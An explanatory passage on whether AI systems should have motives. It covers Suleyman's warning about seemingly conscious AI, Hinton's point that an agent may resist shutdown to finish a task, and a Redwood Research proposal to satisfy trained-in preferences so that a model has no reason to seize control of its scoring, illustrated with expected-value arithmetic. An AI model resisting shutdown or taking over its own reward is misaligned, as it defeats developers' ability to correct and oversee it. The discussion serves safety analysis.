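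Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, objects to building motives into AI mainly because of how people would respond. In a 2025 essay he warned against "seemingly conscious AI" and listed intrinsic motivation among the features that could produce it, along with memory and a sense of self. He expects people to come to believe that such a system can suffer and to demand rights for it. He also argues that an AI with its own desires would seem like an independent being rather than something that serves people.

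The history of robots supports the first part of his argument. Children excused a broken Kismet and owners held funerals for their Aibos, though neither machine could hold a conversation. An AI that spoke fluently of its love for humanity would be far more persuasive. But Suleyman's warning applies less to drives that users never see. It also doesn't address Hinton's point about subgoals. An agent may resist being switched off because this would interrupt its task, even if its designers avoided giving it any inner life. Leaving out motives is the safest choice for systems that mostly answer questions, but this is less clear for agents that work for days without supervision.

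### Satisfying the preferences that training leaves behind

Training may give AI systems motives that nobody intended, whether or not their designers build in drives. In 2026 Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested that developers should satisfy such preferences when this takes few resources, as long as they have not caught the system behaving dangerously. For example, a model might have learned to want a high score for its own sake. Recording a high score takes almost no resources, and refusing gives the model a reason to seize control of the scoring.

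Developers can use satiation for safety by promising a model a high score for good behaviour, which leaves it little to gain from taking over the scoring. Suppose a model values a perfect score at 1 and expects 0.3 if it cooperates. If an attempt to take over the scoring has a 40 per cent chance of earning a perfect score and otherwise earns nothing, it is worth 0.4, so the model has a reason to try. If the developers promise a score of 0.9 for good behaviour, cooperating becomes the better choice.

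The calculation changes if the model's appetite has no limit. If taking over would be worth 1,000 to it, even a 1 per cent chance of success is worth 10, more than any gift that is easy to provide. The developers also have to know what the model is driven to obtain, and the model has to predict that they will provide it as promised. Developers also use reward to teach, and a model that gets a high score regardless of its work may learn nothing from it. They would therefore have to give the extra reward outside training or after the work was finished.

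This proposal is more modest than engineering a drive. Developers could try it on present systems without defining care or connecting a hypothalamus to a language model. It makes a model with selfish but limited wants less likely to rebel, but the model remains as indifferent to people as before.
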